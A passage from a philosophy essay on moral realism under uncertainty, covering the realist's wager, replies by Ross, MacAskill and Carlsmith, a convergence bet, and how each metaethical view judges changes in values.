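The conditions are also correlated. If powerful civilisations must be good at philosophy, as Wei Dai suggests, the last five conditions would tend to hold or fail together. Suppose three quarters of civilisations are good at philosophy and have a 95 per cent chance of meeting each of these five, while the rest have a 35 per cent chance. The average chance for each condition is still 80 per cent, but the chance of meeting all five is 58 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if they were independent. With the first two conditions still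 at 80 per cent each, the chance of meeting every condition is 37 per cent.

Other considerations lower the figure. An 80 per cent chance of never drifting is optimistic. If a civilisation had a 1 per cent chance of losing its values each century, its chance of still holding them would fall below 80 per cent after 23 centuries and to about 37 per cent after 100. Correlations can also be negative, because a civilisation may be less likely to accept the moral truth it finds if that truth is more demanding.

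The list is most useful for showing where optimists and pessimists disagree. It is less useful as a calculation. It also treats success as all or nothing, although a civilisation that got most of morality right for a million years would surely have achieved something.

### Acting as if realism were true

Some people think that they can ignore this uncertainty when deciding what to do. According to the realist's wager, nothing matters if realism is false, so a person loses nothing by acting as if it is true. Reducing Suffering's *Why the Modesty Argument for Moral Realism Fails* expresses the wager as an expected value, where *p* is the probability of realism and *V* is the value of an action if realism is true:

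$$\text{expected value} = p \times V + (1-p) \times 0 = pV$$

If every action has zero value when moral realism is false, the best action is the same whether the probability of realism is 99 per cent or 1 per cent. But assigning zero assumes that nothing matters without realism, which subjectivists and constructivists deny.

Jacob Ross (2006) argues more narrowly, in *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, that people deciding how to act should set aside any theory on which no action is better than any other, however probable that theory is. This covers nihilism but not anti-realism in general. When a theory implies only that less is at stake, Ross compares its probability and its stakes with those of its rivals. Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident in a theory on which one option is better by 1 unit, and 10 per cent confident in a theory on which another option is better by 20. She should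 follow the less probable theory, because a tenth of 20 is more than nine tenths of 1. If its margin were only 5, she should follow the more probable one.

MacAskill replied in *The Infectiousness of Nihilism* (2013) that the principle behind Ross's argument conflicts with more plausible principles of rationality and leads to circular preferences. He also saw a wider problem for calculations of this kind, because nihilism arguably gives actions no value at all rather than a value of zero. An average can't include a missing value, so even a small chance of nihilism could leave the whole average undefined.

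The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tests the wager, as applied to non-naturalist realism, by asking which bets its defenders would accept. In his example, Martha, an angel who knows the truth about metaethics, offers someone $100 if this kind of realism is true, but will burn that person, their family and a hundred innocent children alive if it is false. Someone who gives this realism a 1 per cent chance and thinks nothing matters if it is false should accept, since the offer has an expected value of a dollar, but Carlsmith thinks it is obviously terrible.

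A less extreme wagerer has a similar problem. Suppose she assigns a 10 per cent chance to non-naturalist realism, 89 per cent to nihilism, and 1 per cent to the view that things matter in a purely natural world. Martha offers her a red button that saves one life if non-naturalist realism is true and a blue button that saves nine lives if it is false. The wagerer should press the red one, giving up a 90 per cent chance of saving nine people for a 10 per cent chance of saving one. If she also thinks everything matters ten times as much under realism, she should press the red button even if the blue one would save 99 people.

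She could avoid this result by giving more credence to the view that things matter without non-natural facts. Carlsmith thinks she should, but adds that she might object to Martha's deals even if nihilism were certain. Nihilism implies that no one is required either to care about burning children or to be indifferent to them. He imagines a tribe that protects its temples because a god lives in them. Its descendants stop believing in the god and find that they love the temples anyway. It would be strange for believers to burn those temples on the grounds that the descendants would lose nothing.

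The wager also gives no guidance on what to expect. A friend of Carlsmith's who was sympathetic to the wager wondered whether to become less confident in evolution because evolution poses a problem for realism. Carlsmith thinks this would be a bad mistake, since a reason to act as if something were true isn't evidence that it is. Likewise, someone who bets on realism has no more reason than before to expect selection to favour true moral beliefs.

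Moorhouse and MacAskill propose a different bet, on convergence. Suppose nobody's values converge, and someone with a billionth of all power can expect the future to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be worth if she had all of it. Multiplying her power by a hundred would gain her about a millionth of that value. Now suppose that humans, aliens and AI systems would broadly converge, and that a surviving civilisation would achieve a tenth of the possible value. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would then gain as much, and they think a person who devoted her life to it could do better. They conclude that people should mostly act as if broad convergence is possible, rather than seek power for themselves. The bet assumes that value in the two cases is comparable, which a subjectivist may doubt, but it doesn't assume that nothing matters without convergence.

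### What each view implies about a change in values

Someone unsure about realism also needs to know what caused a change in values before judging it. The table shows what to expect under each view when selection changes a population's values, as it did in the colony, and when people change their values for reasons.

| View | Selection drives the change | Reasoned revision drives the change |
|---|---|---|
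| Non-naturalist realism | Reaches the truth only by luck, unless something links truth to survival | Moves towards the truth if reasoning can correct the values people start with |
| Naturalist realism | Moves towards the truth where wrongdoing harms the wrongdoer, and often away from it where victims are powerless | Moves towards the truth if people can tell which natural facts are the moral ones |
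| Informed subjectivism, Street's constructivism | Usually a loss, though it sometimes corrects a mistake | Usually a gain, by the standards of the people who reflect |
| Simple subjectivism | A loss to anyone who dislikes the result | The same, though people who value argument have a reason to welcome it |
| Expressivism | Gives no reason to think that the successors judge better | An improvement if the person judging it admires how the successors came to think as they do |
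| Error theory | Neither better nor worse | Neither better nor worse |

On most of these views, reasoning is a more promising cause of value change than selection, and selection isn't clearly better on any of them. A person can therefore prefer change through reasoning without first settling whether realism is true. This preference holds only on average. People who reason carefully from bad starting points can end up further from the truth, and a simple subjectivist may hate the conclusion of a good argument. It may also be unclear whether arguments caused a change, as when the Mormon Church gave up polygamy.
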